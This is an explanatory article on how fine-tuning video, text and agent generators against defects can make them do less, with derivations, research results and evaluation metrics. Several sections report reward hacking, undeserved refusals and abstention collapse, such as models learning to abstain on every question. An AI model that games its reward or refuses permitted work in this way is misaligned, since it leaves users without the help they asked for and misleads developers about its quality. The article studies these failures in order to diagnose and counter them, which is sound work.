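# When Fine-Tuning Against Defects Makes Generators Do Less

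## Generators, fine-tuning and the output that does nothing

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, video or a series of computer actions in response to a written request, called a prompt. After the main round of training, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further to remove faults from its outputs. Fine-tuning can have the side effect of making the model do less, which accounts for part of the drop in faults.

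Fine-tuning a video generator on human preferences can remove defects but also reduce motion. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) shows side-by-side frames from a model before and after this fine-tuning, for a prompt requesting a popping dancer in a studio making precise, isolated movements. The original model draws deformed limbs, while the fine-tuned model draws clean limbs that barely move.

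An output's activity is how much it does, such as the amount of motion in a clip or the number of claims in an answer. A defect is a fault that training penalises. The null output is the one with the least activity in its medium, and its form varies by medium.

| Medium | Activity | Typical defect | Null output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Motion of people, objects and camera | Distorted limbs, flicker | A frozen clip |
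| Factual text | Claims made | A false claim | "I don't know" |
| Safety-sensitive chat | Help given with the request | A harmful passage | A refusal |
| Agents (models that act through software) | Steps taken, such as edits and commands | A damaging action | No action |

Few outputs do nothing at all. Most of the loss in practice comes from outputs that do too little, such as a slow-motion clip, a vague paragraph or an agent run that stops halfway through a job.

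A null output is sometimes the right one. A chatbot should refuse to help someone build a weapon, and it should answer "I don't know" when asked how many coins are in the user's pocket. An agent is right to halt before deleting a company's only backup, and a video of a still lake at dawn should have very little motion. These null outputs are deserved, because anything more active would have been worse. A null output is undeserved when the model could have given a more active one that served the request without unacceptable harm. Examples include a refusal to explain how to stop a frozen computer program and a video of a dancer who doesn't move. For factual questions, the judgment also depends on the model, since "I don't know" may be deserved from a small model but not from a larger one that could give the answer. A count of refusals or still clips therefore means little until someone has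 sorted the prompts by whether a null output is deserved.

### How developers fine-tune a generator

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible output y for a prompt x. It builds the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before fine-tuning, it only continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model to imitate chosen examples, here questions followed by answers. The training raises the probability of each token in the example answers. It includes no examples of what to avoid, and the model learns the examples' flaws as well as their strengths.

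For many qualities, it is hard to write an exemplary answer but easy to compare two answers. Developers therefore collect preference pairs, which are two outputs for the same prompt with a label marking the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) that shares its main title with Lambert's book, gives an example from a public dataset. A user asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, warns that political positions change, and recommends checking a recent source. The user preferred the second reply, which was more up to date but also longer and more cautious. The label records the preference but not the reason for it. Training uses many such pairs to estimate which differences mattered, and the estimate can be wrong.

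The usual way to turn these labels into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a chance of one half. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the chance, so the comparisons determine only relative merit.

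A reward model is a model trained to predict human judgements in this way. Developers typically take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the collected pairs, where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the generator produces outputs, the reward model scores each one, and training shifts the generator towards those that scored well. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

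Left to chase the score alone, the generator can drift into outputs on which the reward model was never trained. The common safeguard is a KL penalty, a charge for moving the fine-tuned model's output distribution away from the original model's. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the outputs that the new model π produces, with π_ref as the original or reference model. The training then maximises

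average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Lambert derives it by first dividing the objective by −β, which gives a quantity to minimise, the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. The next step multiplies the original distribution, π_ref, by exp(r/β) and divides by a normalising constant Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to minimise then equals the KL divergence between π and this reweighted distribution, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best π is the reweighted distribution.

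The reweighting can be strong. Suppose a model produces output A 10% of the time and output B 90% of the time, and A's reward is higher by 1. With β = 0.5, the odds of A rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its share goes from 10% to about 45%. With β = 0.25, the factor is e⁴ and the share reaches about 86%. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so the size of the rewards matters as well as their ranking. An output that the original model never produces keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula is a good guide to which way it moves.

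Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula round so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is impractical to compute, since it sums over every possible output. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from the preference pairs:

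L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ), averaged over the pairs.

Each training step makes the winner more probable and the loser less probable, and the step is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), once the winner is more probable than the loser, the loss is more sensitive to the loser's probability, and training lowers that probability faster than it raises the winner's. So what the rejected outputs have in common can matter as much as what the preferred ones share.

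Most video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a clip appears. The probability of a finished clip is not readily available for these models, so the version of DPO that Wu and colleagues describe uses denoising error instead. Training lowers the model's error on the preferred clip and raises it on the rejected clip, in each case relative to the reference model's error on the same clip.

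Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each output against others sampled for the same prompt. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second large model to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead. For G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

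A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

In its basic form, every token of the output receives this same advantage. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If four outputs earn rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are about −0.6 for the first three and +1.7 for the last. Because the comparison is relative, a mediocre output becomes more probable if the other outputs in its group are worse. When all the rewards are equal, that group provides no training signal.

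The reward in GRPO can come from a reward model or from a program that checks the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. If the checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, an empty output scores the same as a wrong guess. The original recipe sampled 64 outputs for each question and put the KL penalty directly into the loss, with a coefficient of 0.04. Later users sometimes leave the penalty out, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does. Without the penalty, the formula for π* no longer applies. The algorithm still limits the size of each update, but no term in the objective keeps the model near its starting point over a long run.

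Developers now combine these methods in long sequences. In some 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, they fine-tune about ten specialist models with SFT and reinforcement learning, then train one final model to match them all.

### Reward hacking, and the opposite tendency

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Liu and colleagues write the true usefulness of an output as u and the learned reward as r̂. Reward hacking begins when training moves towards outputs with a high r̂ but no correspondingly high u. This can happen even if the reward model is accurate on average over its training pairs, because training pushes the generator towards outputs that the reward model overrates, including kinds that were rare or absent in those pairs. According to Lambert, the familiar symptom is a training score that keeps rising after performance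 in actual use has begun to fall.

A motionless dancer fits the definition if the developers wanted better videos of dancing. This can happen without a faulty reward model. DPO has no separate reward model, but what the annotators marked as better can still differ from what the developers hoped the marks would represent.

These methods don't inherently favour inactivity, and the best-known distortion in chatbots is towards longer output. People and automatic judges tend to rate longer answers higher even when they are no better, which is called verbosity bias, and models trained on such ratings become long-winded. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that RLHF lengthened answers on all three datasets they tested, and that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the apparent improvement over SFT. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*,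 Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used two datasets in which the preferred answers were only some 5 to 8% longer than the rejected ones, yet DPO produced answers about twice as long on average.

The DPO loss explains the direction of that jump, though not its size. It trains the model to favour winners over losers, so if the winners are systematically longer or calmer, the model learns to produce longer or calmer output. Wu and colleagues compare video annotators' preference for slow-motion clips to the preference for long answers among judges of text.

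Whether a model learns to write more or less therefore depends on the judge. Developers often use a language model as the judge instead of people. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that DPO on labels from GPT-4o gave outputs about 200 characters longer than DPO on labels that favoured the larger of two models. Language models also differ as judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), several favoured an expanded version of an answer over the original, while Claude slightly favoured the original.

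Reward models have also changed over time. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on short and long versions of correct answers. An older model favoured the long versions. Several newer ones, which their developers had trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, penalised it, sometimes to the point of scoring a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one. All five, however, gave lower scores to answers that opened with an expression of doubt, even when the doubt was justified because the answer was wrong. Training a chatbot against one of these newer models could therefore push it to write less and sound more certain.

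Length is an unreliable measure of activity, because padding makes an answer longer without adding a claim, and a short answer can still make a bold one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to GRPO. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and on open-ended factual questions they were less often correct.

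## Why penalising defects can pay for inactivity

A defect-only reward is a training signal that decreases with each defect and does not increase with activity. The null output often gets the highest score under such a reward because it contains no defects.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, met a literal case while looking for a way to train video generators to produce natural motion. For each pixel, they measured how much of the change in brightness the estimated motion fails to explain:

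δ = ∂I/∂t + u · ∇I,

where I is brightness, u is the pixel's estimated velocity and ∇I is how sharply brightness varies across the frame. Flicker makes δ large. In a frozen clip nothing changes and nothing moves, so δ is zero everywhere. Real footage scores worse than that, because changing light and sensor noise always leave some change in brightness unexplained. Ye and colleagues found that minimising δ² directly produced blurry, static video.

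Few rewards favour the null output this plainly. With most, the push towards inactivity depends on how developers calculate the score and how the training algorithm uses it. Simple models with invented numbers show how large each effect can be.

### Grading the whole answer right or wrong

Suppose a language model gets each claim wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. An answer with n claims is entirely correct with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 73% for 3 claims and 12% for 20. If the reward is 1 for a flawless answer and 0 for anything else, the 3-claim answer gets six times as much reward on average as the 20-claim answer, even though each claim is equally likely to be correct in both.

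Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained two small open models with a reward of this kind. An answer earned 1 if a judge found no unsupported or contradictory sentence in it, and 0 otherwise. With Qwen3-4B, the share of flawless answers rose from 21% to 41%, while the average number of factual claims fell from 16.0 to 11.7. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the flawless share rose from 21% to 51%, while the average number of claims fell from 19.4 to 8.6. Coverage, scored against a checklist of key points for each question, also fell, from 0.46 to 0.33 for Qwen and from 0.36 to 0.16 for Llama.

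These averages give a rough estimate of how much of the improvement came from writing less. If every claim in an answer is equally likely to be wrong, the original Qwen model's figures imply an error rate of about 9% per claim. At that rate, 32% of answers with 11.7 claims would be flawless, so shortening alone would explain a little over half of the rise. For Llama, the same calculation predicts that 50% of answers would be flawless at 8.6 claims, so shortening would explain nearly all of the rise to 51%. The calculation is only a guide, because it ignores variation in answer length and the tendency of errors to cluster, but it suggests that the Llama model became hardly any more reliable per claim.

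Defects can thus fall because a model does less at the same defect rate, or because it produces fewer defects per unit of activity. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, found mostly the second. They also used an all-or-nothing reward, which was 1 unless a judge found a contradiction between the answer and documents retrieved from the web, and combined it with a KL penalty. When their trained model wrote biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Cutting claims at random would have left only about 4 correct ones, so the model had mostly dropped false claims.

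Total claims fell by a larger fraction here than in Wang and colleagues' Qwen experiment, so the total alone would have been misleading. The number of correct claims, called the detail level, is more informative. The starting points also differed. About 70% of the original claims in the biographies were false, so the model could cut many claims without losing any true ones.

### Grading by the share of correct claims

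Precision, the share of an answer's claims that are correct, is a common alternative to all-or-nothing grading. If each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, expected precision is 90% whether the answer has 3 claims or 20. Precision therefore doesn't reward writing less unless something else makes short answers score better.

One reason is that a model may state its surest claims first. Suppose the first claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, the second 2%, and so on. An answer that stops after 3 claims has an expected precision of 98%, against 89.5% for one that continues to 20. Stopping early raises the score, and the claims that are kept are more reliable than those dropped. But the shorter answer also leaves out many later claims that would have been correct.

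Selection can have the same effect even when all claims are equally reliable. Some training methods sample several answers to each question and keep only the best. Short answers reach perfect precision more often, because a few claims can all be right by luck. Suppose a developer samples ten answers, five with 3 claims and five with 20, and each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the developer keeps the most precise answer and breaks ties at random, that answer is a short one about 87% of the time. Short answers also get the worst scores, since one error among 3 claims lowers precision by a third, but the developer discards those answers.

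Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For fine-tuning, they used the most precise of ten sampled responses to each question. Averaged over six benchmarks, precision rose from 45% to 56%, but the number of correct claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Reinforcement learning with GRPO on precision alone raised the number of correct claims from 23.5 to 30.0 and cut incorrect claims from 22.1 to 10.1.

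The exact formula may explain part of the difference. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues calculated the precision reward as F/(T + 1), where F is the number of correct claims and T the total. They added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but it also favours longer answers. If every claim is correct, an answer with one claim earns 0.5 and an answer with fifty earns 0.98. GRPO also learns from low-scoring samples, not just the best one, so it penalises short answers that turn out wrong. Not all the extra claims were useful, however. A judge preferred the new model's answers to the original's only 43.5% of the time, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues attributed to less relevant facts.

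### Counting defects under a KL penalty

Other rewards subtract a fixed amount for each defect. With a KL penalty, the optimal model is the original one with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then renormalised, where r is the output's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The effect on activity follows from a short derivation.

Let a be an output's activity. Suppose that the number of defects D in the original model's outputs follows a Poisson distribution with mean λa. This distribution describes counts of independent events, and λ is the average number of defects per unit of activity. If each defect costs c, the reward is −cD and the weight on an output is exp(−cD/β). The weight on a whole activity level is the average of this over the outputs at that level. For a Poisson count with mean m, the average of s^D is exp(−m(1 − s)). Putting m = λa and s = e^(−c/β) gives

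π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(−λa(1 − e^(−c/β))).

The weight falls exponentially with activity, although activity appears nowhere in the reward.

For example, suppose the original model's activity follows a Gamma distribution with shape 4 and rate 0.4, which has a single peak and a mean of 4/0.4 = 10. Let λ = 0.4, so the average output has 4 defects, and let c/β = 2. Multiplying a Gamma curve by exp(−ka) gives another Gamma curve whose rate is higher by k. Here k is 0.4 × 0.865 = 0.346, so mean activity falls to 4/0.746, or about 5.4.

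Mean defects fall much further, from 4 to about 0.29, because the reweighting also favours the cleaner outputs at each level of activity. The reweighting multiplies activity by 0.54 and defects per unit of activity by e^(−2), or 0.135. At the original defect rate, outputs with a mean activity of 5.4 would still have about 2.1 defects each, so lower activity accounts for half of the drop. But this share depends on the order of the calculation. Applying the cleaner rate first takes defects from 4 to 0.54, and the lower activity then takes them to 0.29, so it accounts for only 7% of the drop. The two factors don't depend on the order, so reporting activity and defects per unit of activity in an evaluation is clearer than reporting a single percentage.

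A harsher penalty makes little further difference to activity. As c/β grows without limit, the weight on each activity level approaches π_ref(a) · e^(−λa), where e^(−λa) is the chance that an output at that level has no defects. Mean activity approaches 4/0.8 = 5. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this limit the filtered model, because it is what remains of the original model after every defective output is discarded. He proves that it is the closest to the original in KL divergence of all models that never produce a defect. In this example, one in sixteen of the original outputs has no defects. Filtering raises the share of nearly still outputs, those with activity below 1, from 0.08% to only 0.9%.

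Total collapse therefore needs more than a heavy penalty. Under a KL penalty, a model can come close to it if the original model already produces some null outputs and almost never produces a clean active one. Suppose 1% of its outputs are refusals, which have no defects. If one in sixteen of the others is clean, filtering raises the share of refusals to 14%. If λ is ten times higher, only about one in 15,000 of the others is clean, and refusals make up over 99% of what remains. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that the optimum under a KL penalty keeps a non-zero probability for every output that the original model could produce. That rules out complete collapse, but in this example the active outputs still share less than 1%. The refusals are justified if the model almost always gets the question wrong, but they are much harder to defend if the request is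 for a long report and every draft contains a small mistake.

### The bonus that restores activity

In the same model, developers can cancel the loss of activity exactly by adding a reward of b for each unit of activity. The bonus multiplies the weight on an output by exp(ba/β), which offsets the effect of the defect penalty when

b = βλ(1 − e^(−c/β)).

With β = 1, c = 2 and λ = 0.4, the break-even bonus is about 0.35, less than half the expected penalty of 0.8 per unit of activity under the original model. A smaller bonus is enough because training can avoid defects by favouring cleaner outputs at the same level of activity. With the bonus, mean activity returns to 10 and mean defects settle at 0.54, compared with 0.29 without the bonus and 4 under the original model.

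Because λ varies between prompts, a single bonus can reward padding on easy prompts and leave the model doing too little on hard ones. With the bonus still at 0.35 and the original activity distribution unchanged, mean activity on an easy prompt with λ = 0.1 rises to about 28, nearly three times the original level. On a hard prompt with λ = 0.8, it still falls to 5.4.

The same variation makes β difficult to choose. Dymetman calculates the value that would make 90% of outputs acceptable under an all-or-nothing reward. That value is about 0.23 if 10% of the original outputs are acceptable and 0.45 if half are. He suggests choosing the target percentage instead and calculating β from it, which requires an estimate of how often the original model produces an acceptable output.

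### Preferences that training amplifies

Preference training can reduce activity a great deal even when annotators favour the less active output only slightly. Suppose that output wins 70% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its score is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. DPO treats β log(π/π_ref) as the reward, so a model that fits these labels must satisfy

β × (change in log odds) = ln(7/3).

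Training therefore multiplies the odds of the less active output by (7/3)^(1/β). If the original model produced the two outputs equally often, the less active one's share becomes 70% at β = 1, 84% at β = 0.5 and 99.98% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the model almost never produces the more active output, even though 30% of judgements favoured it.

Annotators can end up favouring calmer clips even if they have no preference for stillness. Take the two clips from the earlier example, one with activity 10 and an average of 4 defects, the other with activity 5 and an average of 2. An annotator who always picks the clip with fewer defects, and picks at random when they tie, will choose the calmer clip about 79% of the time. Each judgement can be correct by the annotator's own standard, and the pairs will still train the model to move less.

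Actual data can be more extreme. Developers often collect only one label per pair, so the winner's recorded win rate is 100%, which no finite change in the odds can fit exactly. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), DPO can be under-regularised for this kind of reason and converge to producing one output every time. The paper describes an alternative, identity policy optimisation (IPO), which reweights outputs by their probability of winning instead of a Bradley-Terry score. The reweighting is limited because a probability can't exceed 1. If two outputs start out equally common and IPO's version of β is 0.1, a 70% win rate gives the less active output a share of 88%, and a unanimous preference gives it 99.3%. All these figures describe a fully fitted model, and developers usually stop DPO well before that point.

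If developers drop the KL penalty and maximise only the expected score, the best policy is to produce the highest-scoring output every time, even if it scores only slightly higher than the alternatives. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* calls this preference collapse.

### Without a KL penalty

With a defect-only reward, the null output is one of many outputs that share the highest score. A model that always refuses therefore scores as well as one that gives a wide range of active, flawless answers, or as any mixture of the two. Dymetman shows that there are infinitely many such optima and that the reward gives no basis for choosing between them. The training process determines which one the model reaches.

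*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for optimism. It proves that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty converges to the optimum closest to the original model. The algorithm learns from the model's own outputs, so each update shifts probability among things the model already does. In the Gamma example, training would converge to the filtered model, which has a mean activity of 5. The paper's experiments fit this account. At equal performance on a new task, models trained with GRPO and no KL penalty stayed closer to the original than models trained by supervised fine-tuning.

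But the tasks in those experiments included answering maths and chemistry questions and having a robot arm pick up a can. Doing nothing earned no reward on any of these, so the results don't show what training leads to when the null output earns full reward. The proof also assumes that any blend of two possible models is itself a possible model, which isn't generally true of neural networks that generate output one token at a time.

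Dymetman shows what can happen when that assumption fails. He considers a model that writes strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and counts a string as correct if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 strings qualify. The model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it has no direct access to the first symbol when it chooses the last. It can still produce correct strings by repeating one symbol. With a weak KL penalty, at β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would have given about half of the probability to the six correct strings that don't repeat a single symbol.

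Null outputs are easy in a similar way. The same refusal or "I don't know" works for almost any prompt, while an active, flawless output has to be different for each one. The model also doesn't have to keep track of a plot, a plan or the position of a dancer's arms when it produces a null output.

It also matters that the model already produces the null output sometimes, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model samples. Most chatbots sometimes decline to answer before this training begins. In one test in *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a first stage of training rewarded only correct answers, and the model stopped abstaining, which means declining to answer because it is unsure. A second stage then rewarded abstention on questions that the model kept getting wrong, but the abstention rate stayed at zero because the model never produced an abstention to reward.

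Finally, the null output benefits from a score that hardly varies. An active output may be flawless on one attempt and faulty on the next, while a refusal gets the same score every time. Because GRPO scores outputs relative to their group, a refusal gains whenever the active attempts in its group fail. If the model gives seven wrong answers, each rewarded −1, and one "I don't know", rewarded 0, the abstention's advantage is +2.6 and each wrong answer's is −0.4. Lowering the abstention reward to −0.99 leaves these advantages unchanged, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks in proportion to the gap between them.

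A model can learn to abstain on every question even if correct answers earn more than abstentions. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on factual questions with rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, most of the groups of samples that could affect how often the model abstained contained only wrong answers and abstentions. The extra reward for a correct answer had no effect in those groups, since none of the samples was correct. With batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. All the rewards within each group were then equal, so learning stopped. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

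The speed of the change is consistent with early runs by Wang and colleagues, in which their Llama model's answers shortened sharply within a few steps under the all-or-nothing reward. They then added a fixed penalty for any answer too short to judge. The fall from 19.4 claims to 8.6 happened with that penalty in place.

A KL penalty works against collapse without removing its cause. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and argues that developers must tune the KL penalty carefully to counter it. In one comparison by Chen, Asai and colleagues, a model trained with a KL coefficient of 0.001 exploited the factuality reward by writing very short, uninformative answers, and raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. Yet they used 0.001 for the larger of their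 two models, so a value that is safe for one model may be too low for another.

### Telling the causes apart

More than one of these effects can operate in the same training run. They leave different signs, however, and respond to different changes.

| Cause | Sign to look for | Change that should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing grading | Answers shorten even though later claims are as reliable as earlier ones | Grade by the share of correct claims |
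| Surest claims first | The original model's error rate rises through each answer, and training removes the later claims | Pay for each correct claim |
| Selection of the best samples | The chosen examples are already less active than the average sample | Choose among samples with similar activity |
| Counted defects under a KL penalty | Activity falls gradually as β decreases, then levels off | Strengthen the KL penalty or add a bonus for activity |
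| Amplified preferences | The loss follows the less active output's win rate and keeps growing as β decreases | Use pairs with equal activity |
| Collapse without a KL penalty | Activity drops suddenly, outputs for different prompts become alike, and group rewards stop varying | Add a KL penalty, or give null outputs no more than failed attempts |

Developers can also treat a gradual loss of variety as a warning, before the outputs become identical. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity keeps declining when training has no KL penalty.

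Developers can also estimate how far a defect penalty should reduce activity before they train anything. They sample from the original model, discard the outputs with defects, and average the activity of the rest for each kind of prompt. If defects build up steadily with activity, as in the Poisson example, this average is the lowest activity that the defect penalty should produce when training also uses a KL penalty. The average in that example is 5, so a trained model with a mean activity of 2 would have lost more activity than removing defects can explain. That would be a reason to check for a bias in the preference labels or a collapse during training.

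## Measuring how much a generator does

A simple way to test a quality metric is to score a null output with it, such as a frozen clip, an "I don't know" or a refusal. If the null output scores near the top, that metric alone can't show whether fine-tuning has improved a model or only made it do less.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They counted an answer as truthful if it made no false claim, so a model that always replied "I have no comment" would get a perfect score for truthfulness. They therefore also scored whether each answer was informative, meaning that it helped to resolve the question. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. A human participant scored 94% and 87%.

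### Motion in video

Many measures of video quality also favour the null output. *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023), a test suite covering 16 aspects of video generation, measures consistency by how similar a clip's frames are to one another, and in a frozen clip they are identical. Its smoothness test removes every other frame and measures how well another model reconstructs the missing frames, which is also easy when nothing moves. Because a static video can do well on these tests, Huang, He and colleagues added a measure of motion called dynamic degree.

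Dynamic degree is based on optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each part of the image moves between two frames. A neural network called RAFT makes the estimate. For each pair of neighbouring frames, the test averages the largest 5% of the flow magnitudes to give m(t), so a small moving subject can count even against a still background. *Edited Endpoints as Partial Goals for Image-to-Video Generation* (2026) gives the full rule. Two neighbouring frames count as moving if

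m(t) > τ, with τ = 6s/256,

where s is the length in pixels of the frame's shorter side. A video is dynamic if the number of moving pairs is at least a quarter of the number of sampled frames, rounded to the nearest whole number. A model's dynamic degree is the share of its videos that pass.

For a landscape video 480 pixels high, the threshold is 11.25 pixels. With 41 frames sampled at 8 per second, 10 of the 40 pairs of consecutive frames must exceed it. The fastest part of the picture therefore has to move at nearly a fifth of the frame's height per second for about a quarter of the clip.

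A pass mark hides some changes and exaggerates others. A clip whose flow falls from 60 pixels to 12 still passes, while one that slows from 12 to 11 fails. *WorldArena* (2026) replaces the pass mark with a smooth score,

S = 1/(1 + exp(−α(v/τ − 1))),

where v is the average flow of the fastest 5% of pixels, τ is the same threshold and α sets the steepness. A clip exactly at the threshold scores 0.5. A frozen clip scores 1/(1 + e^α), which is 0.27 if α is 1 but only 0.007 if α is 5. With a low α, the null output gets more than half the score of a clip at the threshold.

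Camera movement can inflate all of these scores. A pan across a street shifts nearly every pixel, even if the people there are frozen. A fine-tuned generator could therefore keep a high dynamic degree while its subjects stop moving.

The WorldScore benchmark's motion accuracy metric reduces this problem. According to *Autoregressive View Model* (2026), it compares flow inside the region that should move according to the prompt with flow outside it. *DynaTokens* (2026) adapts the metric for moving cameras by using the median background flow instead of the maximum, which is unstable when the camera moves. It also sets the subject's flow to zero if the software can't find the subject, so a distorted or missing subject lowers the score. It leaves out WorldScore's measure of motion magnitude because camera movement dominates it.

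Defects can also be measured as motion. The method in *GeoFlow* (2026), which keeps a scene's geometry consistent, reduced average flow from 6.9 pixels to 2.6. The paper argues that this drop overstates the loss of real motion, because the original model's flow included drifting textures, wobbling backgrounds and objects that changed shape. *FlowMo* (2025) offers a similar explanation for a much smaller change. Its method for making motion more coherent raised smoothness by about two points on each of two generators and lowered dynamic degree by a little over one point.

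These explanations are plausible, but measuring flow alone can't confirm them, because flow would also fall if the method had suppressed real movement. *GeoFlow* therefore prompts a vision-language model to rate motion while ignoring artefacts, although such a judge may favour suppressed motion. Another check is to run both generators on prompts for still scenes filmed with a fixed camera. Most of the flow in those clips comes from artefacts, so the difference between the two generators gives a rough idea of how much artefact flow the method has removed.

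### How Fréchet Video Distance can improve as motion disappears

Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which Unterthiner and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares a set of generated videos with a set of real ones. A network trained to recognise human actions converts each video into a list of numbers, called features. FVD treats the features of each set as a normal distribution and calculates

FVD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^(1/2)),

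where μ is the mean, Σ is the covariance, and r and g stand for real and generated. Lower is better.

FVD penalizes frozen clips because real videos move, but it adds up differences of every kind, so better-looking frames can outweigh a complete loss of motion. If the features are independent, each contributes the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose there are two features, one for appearance and one for motion. The original model matches real videos except that its mean for appearance is off by 3, so its FVD is 9. After fine-tuning, that mean is off by only 1, but every clip is frozen. If the motion feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in real videos, and both are 0 in the frozen clips, FVD improves from 9 to 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25.

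In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) found that FVD responds much more to the quality of individual frames than to faults in motion. One reason is that the action-recognition network it relies on can often identify an action from a single frame, for example by recognising a swimming pool. They also lowered a model's FVD by selecting among its videos, without improving the motion. Using features from networks trained on video without action labels reduced the bias.

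### The DEVIL protocol

A motion score must also account for the prompt, since a good video of a sleeping cat should contain less motion than one of a car chase. Liao, Lu and colleagues built the DEVIL protocol around this idea in *Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2024). Its roughly 800 prompts are spread evenly over five grades, from static to very high motion. GPT-4 assigned the grades and six people corrected them.

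DEVIL measures change between frames, between longer segments and over the whole video. It uses optical flow and other measures, such as how often patterns repeat and how much the later frames add to the first. It weights these measures to match human ratings, then averages the three levels into one motion score per video.

Liao and colleagues then calculate two properties of each model. Dynamics range is the gap between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the model's motion scores. Dynamics controllability is how often, given two prompts with different grades, the model produces more motion for the prompt that calls for more.

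A model needs both controllability and range. Of the 11 models tested, the commercial generator GEN-2 had the highest controllability, 80.8 out of 100, but the lowest range, 27.8. FreeNoise-Lavie had the widest range, 63.4, but its controllability was 58.2, not far above the 50 expected by chance. Controllability depends only on the order of the scores, so a model could get 100 even if its sprinter moves only slightly more than its sleeper.

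The study also found that videos with more motion scored lower on every quality metric in its main comparison:

| Quality metric | Correlation with motion |
|---|---|
| Subject consistency | −0.89 |
| Background consistency | −0.79 |
| Motion smoothness | −0.64 |
| Naturalness, rated by a language model | −0.52 |
| Visual quality | −0.25 |

These correlations don't all have the same explanation. Consistency metrics compare frames, so they penalise even flawless motion. A real runner also looks different from one frame to the next. Naturalness doesn't depend on frames being alike, so its negative correlation is better evidence that these generators made more mistakes when they produced more motion. In both cases, a model could raise its average score by producing videos with less motion.

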